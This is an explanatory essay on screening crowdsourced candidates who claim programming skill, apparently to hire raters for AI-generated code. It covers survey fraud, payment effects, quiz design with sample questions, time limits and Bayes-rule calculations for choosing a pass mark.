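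An employer can ask for proof when a claim leaves a record. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that sought MTurk members who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 people began it, and all but 33 left when the researchers asked for a screenshot. Most of those who left probably didn't have the reviews, though some may have had them and not wanted to bother.

Ebert and colleagues asked candidates to open a GitHub page and type in the number they saw there, which they could easily make up. Asking candidates to add a given word to their public GitHub profile would be a stronger check, because it requires access to the account. The employer can then read the code and the reviews on it. But many good developers have no public work because their code belongs to the companies they work for, so a missing profile shouldn't count against anyone.

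The time at which a study opens also affects who applies. Prolific gives places to whoever signs up first, and most participants in Ebert and colleagues' first round were students, perhaps because they had more free time to look for studies. The researchers recommend opening places at different times of day, on weekdays and weekends.

### Taking in candidates in batches

Alami and colleagues recruited software professionals on Prolific for three studies. For the first, in May 2022, they accepted at most 50 screening responses a day so they had time to read each one. They removed people who did not work in a suitable team or role, and then those who answered "false" to a basic statement about agile development, a common way of organising software projects. Finally, they read each person's comments on a formal definition of software quality. Some people had copied the question into the answer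 box, and others admitted knowing nothing about the subject.

Of 914 people, 436 qualified. A second study with the same method received 1,000 responses, and 480 people qualified. These shares are much higher than the one Reid and colleagues found, but they can't be compared directly with it because Alami and colleagues asked no programming questions in these studies and judged the comments by eye.

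The third study asked candidates to write a short function, explain three kinds of testing and describe a project they had worked on. It also warned them that the researchers would check for AI-written answers. This time 197 of 200 people qualified, but 30% of those who started had dropped out. Alami and colleagues suspect that the warning scared off unqualified people, who would have risked a rejection on their Prolific record. The prospect of an interview may also have put people off, or competent engineers may have decided that 75 pence was too little for writing code and two short essays.

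Ryan and colleagues report that 99.5% of responses in this third study were valid, with 562 of 565 people qualifying. This percentage overstates how well the screening worked, because 365 of them were participants from the first study whom the researchers had already vetted.

Working in batches gives the employer time to read responses and lets it stop recruiting as soon as it has enough people. If half of the first 50 candidates misunderstand a question, the employer can also fix it before the next 50 see it. The method takes a lot of labour, as Alami and colleagues concede, but an employer that needs 30 raters can manage it.

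Employers should pay candidates for their time even if they fail. Kaur and colleagues paid $0.52 for a three-minute screening survey. Alami and colleagues advise paying no more than Prolific's recommended £9 an hour for screening and offering more once people qualify, because high screening fees attract unqualified people. Their evidence for this is thin, since the share of unqualified people was lower in the study that paid £0.75 than in the two that paid £0.50, and they report that unqualified people applied regardless of the fee. A low rate may be enough for a three-minute survey, but few good programmers will take a 45-minute grading test for it. Paying only those who pass would be worse, because it punishes people who fail honestly and gives everyone another reason to cheat.

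### Does payment cause the fraud?

Ryan and colleagues reviewed the common screening techniques and found none that reliably stops fraud in anonymous surveys. They argue that money attracts fraud, so rather than better screening, they recommend that researchers invite only developers they know, pay nothing, or both. Their own unpaid survey had 1,048 eligible respondents and little or no sign of fraud, though the first author spent at least an hour a day for three months promoting it on social media.

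*Identifying Fraudulent Responses in a Study Exploring Delivery Options* (Ruby et al., 2025) describes a Canadian survey about births in pregnancies with diabetes. In seven months, patients and health professionals sent in 73 responses, of which 54 were eligible. On 11 October 2023, the researchers began offering a $5 gift card. Between 14 and 16 October, they received 2,440 more responses and discarded all of them.

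Ruby and colleagues name other things that may have contributed. The surge came over a weekend, anyone could open and share the survey's link, and the software did not record internet addresses. But the link had been public for months without such a surge, so the gift card was very probably the trigger. The open link allowed so many responses to arrive in three days.

Ryan and colleagues' other comparisons are weaker because nobody randomly assigned studies to pay participants or not, and the studies also differ in topic, recruitment method and how hard the researchers looked for fraud. Several paid studies in their list had hardly any trouble. One gave a $15 gift card to 29 developers whom the researchers had approached directly, and kept every response. Another offered a prize draw to people it emailed through GitHub and kept 493 of 502. Danilova and her colleagues kept 22 of 129 people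 from one source and 28 of 47 from another, even though both groups had a financial reward. Unpaid surveys also get bad answers. *Under the Bridge* (2023) describes trouble with trolls when recruiting software developers for research.

*Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment that asked 2,275 American adults about flu vaccination. Some had to give a particular answer to qualify for a paid survey, while a control group had no reason to lie. By comparing the groups' answers, the researchers estimated that 10.5% to 22.8% of ineligible people lied when payment was at stake. Larger payments did not increase the rate.

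So Ryan and colleagues are right that payment leads some people to lie. Even the lowest of those rates would be a serious problem when recruiting for a rare skill. If 2% of people are Rust programmers, as in the earlier example, about 84% of those who claim to be would be impostors. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that paying less makes people more honest. It also paid people for only one online survey, so it can't show how they would behave when a lie could earn them $280 an hour.

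Offering no reward gives cheats less reason to respond, but it can also make each genuine response more expensive. *Digital Deception*, a review of survey fraud, describes a 2024 comparison of three rewards for a survey advertised on social media. With a $15 reward, the researchers spent $339 on advertising to get 142 genuine responses. With $5 they spent $864 to get 148, and with no reward they spent $1,398 to get 24. Including the reward, each genuine response cost about $17, $11 and $58 respectively, not counting anything the researchers spent on fraudulent responses.

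Employers can rarely recruit unpaid graders. People may answer a ten-minute survey out of goodwill, but they won't compare code for 20 hours a week without pay. Volunteers on public sites such as BigCodeArena do grade code for free, but they choose their own requests, and an employer can't assign them the pairs of code samples it needs graded.

### Inviting developers the employer already knows

The other half of Ryan and colleagues' advice, to invite only known developers, applies much better here. An employer can ask its own engineers, former contractors or, as METR did, a project's maintainers. It can see what these people have written and reviewed, and they have a reputation to lose. Inviting them privately also avoids posting a public link that strangers could find.

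People who did good work on an earlier project are probably the best candidates. When Alami and colleagues needed interviewees for their third study, they contacted the 365 participants they had already vetted, along with the 197 new ones. Of those 562 people, 159 (28%) answered the next survey, whereas about 3% of the students on Tahaei and Vaniea's mailing list responded. An employer that expects to need raters again should keep a list of the good ones, with their permission.

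Good developers are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers because they usually have well-paid jobs. GitHub forbids unsolicited emails, so researchers can't recruit more by emailing strangers there. Raters from one company or circle of friends may also share the same taste in code, which matters if the grades are supposed to reflect what programmers in general prefer. Even a developer with an excellent record can paste the work into a chatbot.

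Most employers will therefore have to hire some people they don't know, but they can check those people by video call. Ryan and colleagues consider video calls the one check that holds up against AI tools, bots and organised fraud, and reject them for surveys only because they take too long and end the respondent's anonymity. Neither objection matters much when an employer is about to pay someone for weeks of work. In one health study that Ryan and colleagues cite, the researchers spoke by video with people who had already passed several other checks, and found that eight were ineligible and seven were eligible. UC Riverside (2026) reports a study in which 2,637 people met the criteria on paper. After automatic fraud checks, manual review and phone or video calls, the researchers accepted 251 as real and distinct people.

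## Writing and testing a programming knowledge quiz

Video calls and grading tests take someone's time for every candidate, so it helps to turn away people who can't program at all first. A knowledge quiz does this in a few minutes, and a computer can mark it. The best-known quiz comes from *Do you really code?*, which supplied the five easy questions that Tahaei and Vaniea gave their recruits.

Danilova and her colleagues learned from their 2020 survey that they needed such a quiz. That survey tested people with a question about one simple program, and Ryan and colleagues count 96 failures among its 129 paid recruits. *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (Serafini, Otto and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly gives the number of failures as 33, which is how many people answered correctly.

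### How the researchers chose their questions

Danilova and colleagues wanted questions that reliably separated programmers from non-programmers, were quick to answer, were hard to cheat on (for instance with a web search), and did not depend on one programming language. These aims partly conflict, because a fact that every programmer knows, whatever their language, is usually one that anyone can look up in seconds.

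The researchers wrote 16 questions. Some asked for the meaning of a term or tested knowledge of binary numbers. Others showed a piece of C-like pseudocode and asked what it did, how to fix it or what it would print.

They then gave the questions to 50 programmers and 100 non-programmers. The programmers were 33 professional developers and 17 computer science students. The non-programmers were economics students and members of Clickworker who said they could not program. A question qualified if at least 98% of the programmers and at most 40% of the non-programmers answered it correctly.

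| Question | Programmers correct | Non-programmers correct | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use for help when programming? | 100% | 6% | yes |
| Which part of this code is the function's parameter (its named input)? | 100% | 13% | yes |
| Which value suits a Boolean (a true-or-false value)? | 100% | 25% | yes |
| What is a recursive function (one that calls itself)? | 100% | 30% | yes |
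| What does a compiler do? | 100% | 33% | yes |
| What does this program output? | 94% | 7% | yes |
| What is the purpose of this sorting code? | 98% | 24% | no |
| What is an algorithm? | 98% | 47% | no |
| How would you fix this "out of range" error? | 76% | 9% | no |
| Which of these are valid hexadecimal (base-16) numbers? | 70% | 6% | no |
| Which of these invented languages have you used? | 98% | 91% | no |

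The program-output question missed the 98% mark, but the researchers used their judgement and kept it. That seems right, since it excluded almost all the non-programmers. The hexadecimal question excluded even more of them, but it would also have excluded 15 of the 50 programmers, many of whom probably never need such numbers at work. The algorithm question let through too many non-programmers, because the word appears in the news often enough for many people to recognise a definition of it.

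The question about invented languages failed because nearly everyone truthfully said they had not used them. These non-programmers had no reason to claim otherwise.

A few of the non-programmers may have known more about programming than they admitted. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, two of the Clickworker members in that group gave their main occupation as developer and one worked in IT security. If some of them could program, the questions distinguish programmers from non-programmers slightly better than the table suggests.

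### When non-programmers had a reason to pass

People who say they can't program and have nothing to gain from a quiz answer it differently from people who want a job. Of the 87 non-programmers who missed the parameter question, 57 chose "I don't know". On the website question, 60 chose "I don't program", an answer that no one pretending to be a programmer would give.

The researchers therefore offered 47 other non-programmers €2 for each correct answer and let them use any source. This test covered the six recommended questions and the one about sorting code.

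| Question | Unpaid group correct | Paid group correct | Correct answers in the paid group that involved a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 33% | 36 of 47 (77%) | 14 |
| Recursive function | 30% | 36 of 47 (77%) | 19 |
| Boolean | 25% | 36 of 47 (77%) | 16 |
| Website used | 6% | 29 of 47 (62%) | 12 |
| Purpose of sorting code | 24% | 29 of 47 (62%) | 0 |
| Function's parameter | 13% | 13 of 47 (28%) | 0 |
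| Program's output | 7% | 12 of 47 (26%) | 1 |

Web searches explain most of the rise in correct definitions. Of the 36 people who correctly defined a recursive function, 19 reported searching the web and 3 reported asking a friend or colleague. At least 14 did neither. They make up 30% of the whole group, which matches the share who answered correctly without payment.

A search engine helps much less with a short, newly written program, because no page states what that program prints. Both of the hard code questions had five answers besides "I don't know", so if all 47 people had guessed blindly, about 9 would have answered each question correctly. The actual numbers, 13 and 12, are not far above that. Most of the increase on these two questions could therefore have come from people guessing when they would otherwise have chosen "I don't know".

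Putting code in a question doesn't ensure that people without programming training will get it wrong. On the sorting question, 62% answered correctly, though nobody reported searching for the answer. Perhaps the answer choices made the code's purpose easy to guess, or a careful person could work it out without training. The code's exact output is harder to guess from its general look.

These results are for people who cheated using a search engine. Chatbots can both define terms and read code, and Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that non-programmers can use them to get past such questions.

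### What the 42% figure means

Danilova and colleagues also tried their best questions on 52 Clickworker members who said they had programming skill. Of these, 22 (42%) did not meet the researchers' criteria.

That is a share of the people who claimed the skill, not of everyone on the platform. Falling short on the quiz does not prove that someone lied, since nobody had independently checked what the 52 could do. Only eight of them gave software developer as their main occupation, and the rest included nine students, a nurse and a nutritionist. Someone who once took a short course may say in good faith that they can program.

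With so few people, the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 56%. In Tahaei and Vaniea's Clickworker sample, 14 of 38 people (37%) missed at least one of five questions, which falls within that range. An employer recruiting there would probably turn away a large minority of those who claim to program, but the share could differ substantially from 42%.

### Setting time limits

A time limit should help if people cheat by looking up answers, as long as programmers still have enough time to answer. The supplement to the 2021 study reports how many of the 50 programmers had answered correctly within certain times.

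| Question | Within 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 50 seconds | 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Website used | 36% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Recursive function | 28% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Compiler | 32% | 86% | 90% | 98% |

A ten-second limit would have rejected most of the programmers on three of these four questions. Even a 25-second limit would have rejected one programmer in seven on the compiler question, although all 50 knew the answer. But people who know they are being timed may answer faster, or may panic and make mistakes, and these figures can't show which.

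In *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers*, Danilova, Horstmann and colleagues (2022) tested how time limits affect screener questions. Their first study had found that the most reliable questions also took the longest to answer. In the new study, they divided 74 computer science students into three groups: one was told nothing about time, one had no limit but was asked to answer as quickly as possible, and one had a strict countdown. Comparing the groups shows whether a question works less well because people hurry or because of the countdown itself.

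Several questions worked well with a limit. The researchers then had 24 non-programmers attempt the quiz against the countdown, and these people did not manage to solve the tasks with sources such as Google. The study recommends six questions:

| Question | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Pick the Boolean value | 30 seconds |
| Define a recursive function | 30 seconds |
| Name a website used for help when programming | 30 seconds |
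| Recognise development environments, the programs in which people write code | 60 seconds |
| Read one value from an array, a numbered list of values | 60 seconds |
| Say what a piece of code is for (it tests whether a number is prime) | 180 seconds |

A candidate who used all the allotted time would finish in six and a half minutes. The time limits are based on students, who are used to timed tests, so an employer should check them on working developers and on people who read English as a second language. The employer can also let candidates start each question when they are ready, as Serafini and colleagues did, so that the countdown covers only that question.

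### What a pass shows

A candidate who passes such a quiz without help knows some common programming terms and can follow a few lines of code. They may still be unable to judge whether code is correct.

All 50 programmers in the 2021 study, from students to lead developers, identified the function's parameter, so the question cannot show which of them are better. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to exclude non-programmers, not weak programmers. The participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues could all read Python, but they recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. Similarly, someone can define recursion correctly without knowing that `numbers.sort()` changes the caller's list.

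An employer should use the quiz only to decide who takes the grading test. Adding obscure questions about hexadecimal numbers would make the quiz harder without making it more like grading.

### Writing new questions

Researchers have used the published questions widely, and anyone can look up the answers, so an employer should write its own. Some of the published questions also become outdated. The correct answer to the website question is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, but a developer who now asks a chatbot instead might honestly say they use none of the sites listed.

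Each wrong answer should look plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject and clearly wrong to a programmer. Every question should also offer "I don't know" as an answer, because some honest people will choose it and the employer won't need to test them further. The quiz software should shuffle the other answers. The following examples are invented and untested.

A question about tools draws on everyday programming experience, for example, "You want to get back yesterday's version of a code file. Which of these would you use?"

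- Git is correct. It records the successive versions of a project.
- Trello is there for people who choose a name they know from the office. It organises tasks.
- Norton is there for people who connect lost files with computer trouble in general. It is a brand of security software.
- Versiograph is a made-up name for people who choose whatever sounds right.

A question about a term works best when the term also has an everyday meaning. "A program throws an exception. What does that mean?"

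- "It signals a problem that other code can deal with" is correct.
- "It leaves out one item that does not fit a rule" uses the everyday meaning of "exception".
- "It deletes data that it no longer needs" uses the everyday meaning of "throw".
- "It has finished unusually fast" is for people who think of "exceptional".

Candidates could answer either of those questions with a search engine, so both need a time limit. A search engine is less useful when the candidate has to name part of a piece of code, as in "What is the parameter of `addTax`?"

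```
function addTax(price) {
    total = price * 1.2
    return total
}
```

- `price` is correct.
- `total` is for people who choose the word that looks most important, since it appears twice.
- `1.2` is for people who think a parameter is a fixed number in a formula.
- `addTax` is for people who confuse a function's name with its input.

If the code also contained the call `addTax(50)`, `50` would be a poor choice for a wrong answer, because many good programmers call it a parameter even though it is strictly an argument.

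For a question like "What does this program print?", the employer needs a program that a candidate can follow in their head within a minute.

```
numbers = [4, 9, 2, 7]
x = numbers[0]
for each n in numbers:
    if n < x:
        x = n
print x
```

- 2 is correct, because the program finds the smallest number.
- 4 is for people who stop reading at the second line.
- 7 is for people who think `x` takes each value in turn and so ends up as the last one.
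- 9 is for people who assume that the program looks for the largest number.
- 22 is for people who expect a loop over numbers to add them up.

A question about purpose needs more careful wrong answers, given how many non-programmers solved the one about sorting. "What does this function do?"

```python
def f(items):
    for i in range(len(items) - 1):
        if items[i] > items[i + 1]:
            return False
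    return True
```

- "It checks whether the items run from smallest to largest" is correct.
- "It sorts the items from smallest to largest" is for people who see neighbouring items compared and don't notice that nothing moves.
- "It finds the largest item" is for people who go by the `>` sign.
- "It checks whether any item appears twice" is for people who notice a comparison of neighbours but don't read which one.

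The function's name is just `f` because a name such as `is_sorted` would give the answer away.

### Adapting the quiz to one language

A quiz in C-like pseudocode can reject competent people who work in other languages. Ryan and colleagues used two of the 2021 questions, about a parameter and a program's output, in their unpaid survey of developers. A Python expert they asked to share the survey warned that the code might stump some Python programmers, and some Python and SQL developers did get it wrong. Many people who use SQL, a language for querying databases, rarely write loops.

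Of the 1,048 respondents, 86 failed one of those questions or one of two attention checks. Three researchers later read everything these 86 people had written in the survey, and at least two of the three judged 74 of them to be genuine. Some of the 74 had failed only an attention check, so the figure doesn't reflect the programming questions alone, and the researchers had no proof of anyone's skill. Still, the result suggests that when nearly all candidates are real programmers, most of those a quiz rejects may be real programmers too.

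An employer that needs graders for one language should write the questions in that language. If it needs graders for several languages, Serafini and colleagues suggest simple Python-like code with `while` loops, which vary less between languages than `for` loops do. For SQL, the employer can show a small table and a query and ask which rows come back, which is the equivalent of an output question.

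A quiz can also check whether a programmer knows the particular language. The question then has to concern something that regular users meet early on and that works differently elsewhere, such as what this Python program prints:

```python
prices = {"tea": 2, "cake": 4}
for p in prices:
    print(p)
```

The answer is "tea" and then "cake", because in Python such a loop goes through the names. Someone who knows PHP might expect 2 and 4, since PHP's simplest loop goes through the values. Someone used to one kind of JavaScript loop might expect the positions, 0 and 1. These wrong answers are meant to identify people who can program but don't know Python. A complete beginner might well guess "tea" and "cake", so this question can't replace the general ones.

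An employer who writes a question to test knowledge of Python specifically has to try it on people who program in other languages. If Python programmers do well on it and non-programmers do badly, the question may only be measuring general programming knowledge. The employer should keep it only if many of the people who program in other languages get it wrong.

### Trying the questions out

The first step is to run the code. Ryan and colleagues changed the text in the published program from "hello world" to "lorem ipsum" to disguise it slightly. In the version they printed, the loop that reverses the text starts one position past the last letter, while the original started at the last letter. In Python or Java, a literal copy of the altered program would stop with an error, so a careful programmer might have hesitated over the intended answer, "muspi merol".

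Next, a handful of people should take the quiz and say what confused them. Serafini and colleagues tried theirs on four professional developers, four computer science students and four non-programmers they knew personally. Some programmers ran out of time on the code questions and said they had needed only a few more seconds, so the researchers raised the limit from 40 seconds to 60.

Twelve people are enough to find an unclear question but not to estimate how many programmers will fail it. If *n* programmers all answer correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 12 programmers that is 25%, and for 50 it is 6%. Serafini and colleagues calculated that they needed 24 programmers and 24 non-programmers to detect a difference between the groups on a question that 90% of programmers and 40% of non-programmers answer correctly. Finding those people also takes work,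 because the pilot's results are only as reliable as the employer's knowledge of who can program.

To find programmers, the researchers invited Upwork freelancers with at least a 90% customer satisfaction score, $1,000 in earnings over the past year and 100 billed hours. Each received $20. An employer could more easily ask its own engineers.

Non-programmers were harder to find. For one of their two groups, the researchers started with 194 Clickworker members and kept 37 after removing people who admitted some programming skill, failed an attention check or used ChatGPT, as well as 31 apparent bots. They asked about programming skill at the start and end, but six people in the other group still got more than half of the questions right and may have been programmers hiding their skill. Colleagues from accounting or sales would be a safer choice, as long as the employer asks whether they program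 as a hobby.

At least some of the non-programmers should earn money for each correct answer and be free to look up answers. Their scores are a better guide to how well a dishonest candidate could do than those of people with no reason to try.

The employer can then calculate what share of each group answered each question correctly, and discard the questions that don't separate the groups, which will probably be most of them. The 2021 study recommended 6 of 16 questions, and only 10 of the 28 that Serafini and colleagues tested met their standard, so it makes sense to write about three times as many questions as the quiz needs.

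Some of the failures were hard to predict. All 50 programmers in 2021 had picked the Boolean value from a short list of words. When Serafini and colleagues turned this into a picture question with 12 possible answers, only 42% of their 26 unaided programmers got it right. Unaided non-programmers did better than programmers on a question with a complicated formula, at 32% against 15%. Both questions were designed to defeat ChatGPT, so ordinary questions should fail less badly, but an employer that rewrites a proven question still needs to retest it.

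The employer should also check which wrong answers people chose. A wrong answer that no non-programmer chooses doesn't make the question harder to guess. If several programmers choose the same wrong answer, the employer should ask them why, because the question may have a second defensible answer.

Timed questions also need testing on the actual survey software. For the first seven programmers in one of Serafini and colleagues' groups, pictures loaded only after the countdown had started. The researchers had to pause the study until the software company fixed the fault.

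Finally, the questions that survive need to be tested on a new group of people. Out of 16 questions, a few will look better than they are because the first group happened to do well on them. The two questions that Ryan and colleagues reused gave similar results with a new group. Among their 1,048 unpaid developers, 0.9% missed the parameter question and 4.9% missed the output question, compared with 0% and 6% of the programmers in the original study.

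## Setting the pass mark

Once an employer knows how often programmers and non-programmers answer its questions correctly, it has to decide how many right answers a candidate needs to pass. Who gets in depends on both the pass mark and who applied.

### From 1,000 applicants to those admitted

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 25% of them can program, which is about the share of paid recruits who passed the programming test in Danilova's 2020 survey. The employer asks two questions, one about a function's parameter and one about a program's output, and admits only people who answer both correctly.

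Danilova and colleagues tested 50 programmers. All 50 found the parameter and 47 also worked out the output, so 94% passed both questions. At that rate, 235 of the 250 programmers would get in and 15 would not.

Of the non-programmers who were not paid for correct answers, 13% found the parameter and 7% worked out the output. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 0.9% who would get both right, or about 7 of the 750 non-programmers. Among those who were paid for correct answers, the rates were 28% and 26%, which gives about 7%, or 53 people. If outside help, such as a chatbot, let 90% of the 750 pass, 675 would get in.

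| Non-programmers who pass both | Programmers admitted | Non-programmers admitted | Programmers among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 235 | 7 | 97% |
| 7% | 235 | 53 | 82% |
| 90% | 235 | 675 | 26% |

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of programmers who pass and *f* the share of non-programmers who pass, the share of programmers among those admitted is:

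bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the same formula for psychological tests, where its name is the positive predictive value.

The rule is easier to apply with odds. Before the quiz there is one programmer for every three non-programmers. The quiz multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is about 13 when 7% of non-programmers pass, so roughly 4.5 programmers pass for every non-programmer. When 90% of non-programmers pass, *s*/*f* is barely above 1 even if every programmer passes, so the quiz hardly changes the odds.

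The employer sees only the total number of people who pass, which is 242, 288 or 910 in the three cases. Leaked answers would be a more likely explanation for a jump to 910 than a sudden improvement in the applicants. The difference between 242 and 288 is harder to interpret, because a slightly better group of applicants would also produce it.

### The same quiz with other applicants

In the next table, the programmers' pass rate stays at 94% and the base rate varies. Each figure is the share of programmers among those admitted.

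| Base rate | 0.9% of non-programmers pass | 7% pass | 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 22% | 2% |
| 25% | 97% | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | 99% | 93% | 51% |
| 90% | over 99% | 99% | 90% |

When very few applicants can program, most of those who pass a quiz will be unskilled, even if only 7% of unskilled applicants pass. Switching from a source where a quarter of applicants can program to one where half can triples the odds that someone who passes is skilled. Using a quiz that is three times better at telling the groups apart has the same effect.

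In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) made the classic case for comparing decisions based on a test with decisions based on the base rate alone. If 98% of 1,000 applicants can program, an employer that admits them all makes 20 mistakes. The two-question quiz would keep out nearly all of those 20 but reject 59 programmers. If both errors are equally bad, the quiz does more harm than good when more than about 94% of applicants can program.

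### Are the two answers independent?

Multiplying 28% by 26% gives the share of people who pass both questions only if the results are independent, meaning that people who get one question right are no more likely than others to get the other right. This is doubtful here because both questions concern the same piece of code. Anyone who has taken a programming course or has a friend who can program has an advantage on both.

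The 94% figure for programmers doesn't depend on this assumption, because every programmer found the parameter. For the paid non-programmers, the share who pass both questions could be as high as 26%, the rate for the harder question. Then 191 of them would be admitted instead of 53, and only 55% of those admitted would be programmers.

Even a milder overlap lets more non-programmers through. Suppose 15% of them know a little programming and answer each question correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 16% of the time. Non-programmers still average about 27% per question, but 14% of them now pass both, and the share of programmers among those admitted drops from 82% to 69%.

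An employer can try its quiz on non-programmers and count how many pass the whole thing. The group needs to be fairly large, since a small one in which nobody passed would prove little. Using unrelated pieces of code for the two questions should also reduce the overlap, though it won't remove the head start.

### Allowing one error

The 15 rejected programmers all identified the parameter but got the output wrong. The employer could admit them by accepting one right answer out of two. All 250 programmers would then pass, but so would 346 (46%) of the non-programmers who try hard, and programmers would make up only 42% of those admitted.

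A longer quiz can tolerate an error much better. Serafini and colleagues recommend six picture questions and give pass rates for several pass marks. The last three columns below apply those rates to the same 1,000 applicants.

| Correct answers required | Programmers who pass | Non-programmers using ChatGPT who pass | Programmers rejected | Non-programmers admitted | Programmers among those admitted |
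|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 82 | under 1 | over 99% |
| 5 of 6 | 94.8% | 0.53% | 13 | 4 | 98% |
| 4 of 6 | 99.6% | 4.17% | 1 | 31 | 89% |

Each question on its own rejects only 4% to 8% of the programmers, but these mistakes add up, so requiring all six correct answers rejects a third of them. Allowing one mistake passes most of those rejected programmers and very few additional non-programmers.

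The pass rates in this table are calculated from the average success rate per question, and they also assume that each person's answers are independent of one another. The 26 programmers gave ten wrong answers to these six questions. The share who got everything right could therefore be anywhere from 62%, if ten different people gave one wrong answer each, to 92%, if two people gave all ten. Among the 33 non-programmers, as many as six could have answered all six questions correctly, which would make their pass rate 18% instead of 0.03%. The non-programmers' rates are also out of date, because Naiakshina and colleagues report that ChatGPT can now get past still pictures.

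### Letting people try again

An employer can also let people who fail retake the quiz with new questions. If the attempts are independent, allowing one retake of the two-question quiz would admit 249 of the 250 programmers. The number of non-programmers admitted would rise from 53 to 101, still far fewer than the 346 who get in when one right answer is enough. A programmer who failed by mistake will probably pass the second time, but a non-programmer still has to guess both answers correctly in the same attempt.

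The employer has to limit the number of attempts. With four tries, a non-programmer with a 7% chance each time has a 25% chance of passing at least once. In Chandler and Paolacci's experiments, some people who had failed to qualify for a study on their first attempt misrepresented themselves to get in. Wessling and colleagues note that people can get around a survey's block on repeat entries by clearing their browser's cookies. An employer should therefore tie attempts to a platform account and never give a candidate the same question twice.

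Adriano and van der Hoek (2016), in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, used a lenient pass mark for work quite close to grading. They paid MTurk workers to say whether particular parts of a Java program contained the cause of a known failure. To pass, candidates had to correctly answer three of five questions about what a program would output if certain lines changed. The test had four versions, and nobody could take the same one twice.

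Of the 1,698 people who finished the test, 648 passed. The pass rate was 57% among self-described professional developers and 35% among everyone else. The researchers had no good explanation for the professionals' failures, but suggested that some didn't take the test seriously. Others may have lied about their profession. Nobody can say whether the pass mark was too strict without knowing why these people failed.

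The pass mark was lenient enough to admit some people who couldn't do the work. Of the 106 who quit partway through the main task and gave a reason, 69 said it was too difficult. A stricter standard, using only answers from non-students with perfect test scores, required the fewest workers and answers. But the researchers narrowed the faults down to fewer lines of code when they instead dropped the answers to certain types of question.

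### Putting a price on each error

The best pass mark depends on what the two errors cost. If *A* is the cost of a false admission and *R* the cost of a false rejection, raising the mark is worthwhile when:

A × (extra non-programmers kept out) > R × (extra programmers rejected)

With the six-question quiz and a base rate of 25%, raising the pass mark from four to five keeps out 27 more non-programmers but rejects 12 more programmers. This is worthwhile unless rejecting a programmer is more than about twice as bad as admitting a non-programmer. Raising the mark from five to six keeps out fewer than four more non-programmers but rejects 69 more programmers, so it is worthwhile only if admitting a non-programmer is at least 18 times as bad as rejecting a programmer. Five is therefore the best pass mark across a wide range of judgments about how bad each error is.

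Serafini and colleagues point out that a pass mark of four out of six gives the largest difference between the two groups' pass rates. Choosing the mark this way implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, because it treats one percentage point of the programmers as equal to one percentage point of the non-programmers. When there are three non-programmers for every programmer, a percentage point of the non-programmers is three times as many people, so each programmer counts three times as much as each non-programmer.

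If each survey response costs 35 pence, as in the earlier recruiting example, and 25% of respondents are programmers, replacing a wrongly rejected programmer costs about £1.50. Wrongly admitting a non-programmer costs £15 if everyone who passes the quiz takes a grading test that pays £15, and that test catches all the non-programmers. A false admission then costs about ten times as much as a false rejection, which favours a pass mark of five out of six.

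If people went straight from the quiz to paid work, the ratio would be far higher. A single task on Project Marlin paid $280, and a rater misled by surface features does harm beyond the wasted pay. The employer could then require all six answers to be correct, but that would reject a third of the programmers, so adding a grading test would make more sense.

A rejected Rust programmer may be very hard to replace, which favours a lenient pass mark. But when few applicants have the skill, a lenient mark also admits many unskilled people for each programmer it gains. If 2% of applicants have the skill, lowering the mark from five correct answers to four admits about one more programmer and 36 more unskilled people. If each unskilled person admitted costs £15, the lower mark is worthwhile only if replacing a programmer would cost more than about £570.

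### The 86 rejected developers

Ryan and colleagues used a strict pass mark in their survey of 1,048 unpaid developers, nearly all of whom could program. They excluded anyone who got any of the four screening questions wrong. Of the 86 people excluded, 51 missed the output question, 9 missed the parameter question, 15 missed the first attention check and 34 missed the second, with some missing more than one.

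The researchers then noticed that some of the excluded answers were thoughtful. One person, asked whom they would contact about a security flaw, had named the other developers in a company chat room. That prompted the review by three investigators.

Each investigator independently marked every respondent "include", "borderline" or "reject". The investigators considered which screening questions the person had missed, which programming languages they used and whether they came from a country where they might have misread the English. They also looked at how much of the survey the person had completed, whether their written comments were convincing and how often they had chosen "I don't know".

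All three investigators chose "include" for 39 people, and two of the three did so for another 32. A majority wanted to reject eight. Each investigator had given a different verdict on the remaining seven, so they discussed those cases together and accepted three. In the end they unanimously judged 40 of the 86 people to be genuine developers. Counting majority decisions, they accepted 74 and excluded 12.

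The researchers acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, as two of the disputed cases show. Both respondents had missed both programming questions and had often answered "I don't know". In two-to-one votes, the researchers accepted one because that person didn't work in a C-like language, and rejected the other because of the "I don't know" answers.

The investigators also knew that everyone they were reviewing had failed. If they had mixed in some respondents who had passed, without knowing which were which, they could have seen how many of the passing respondents they doubted too. A convincing comment about a company's security habits is good evidence that someone works in software, but weaker evidence that they can follow a loop.

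Even so, the result is about what Bayes' rule predicts. If 99% of 1,000 people can program, the two-question quiz rejects 59 programmers and 9 non-programmers, so 86% of those it rejects are programmers. The investigators' 74 out of 86 is also 86%, but the exact match is a coincidence, because at least 26 of the 86 had failed only attention checks. If only 25% can program, the same quiz rejects 15 programmers and 697 non-programmers, so just 2% of those it rejects are programmers.

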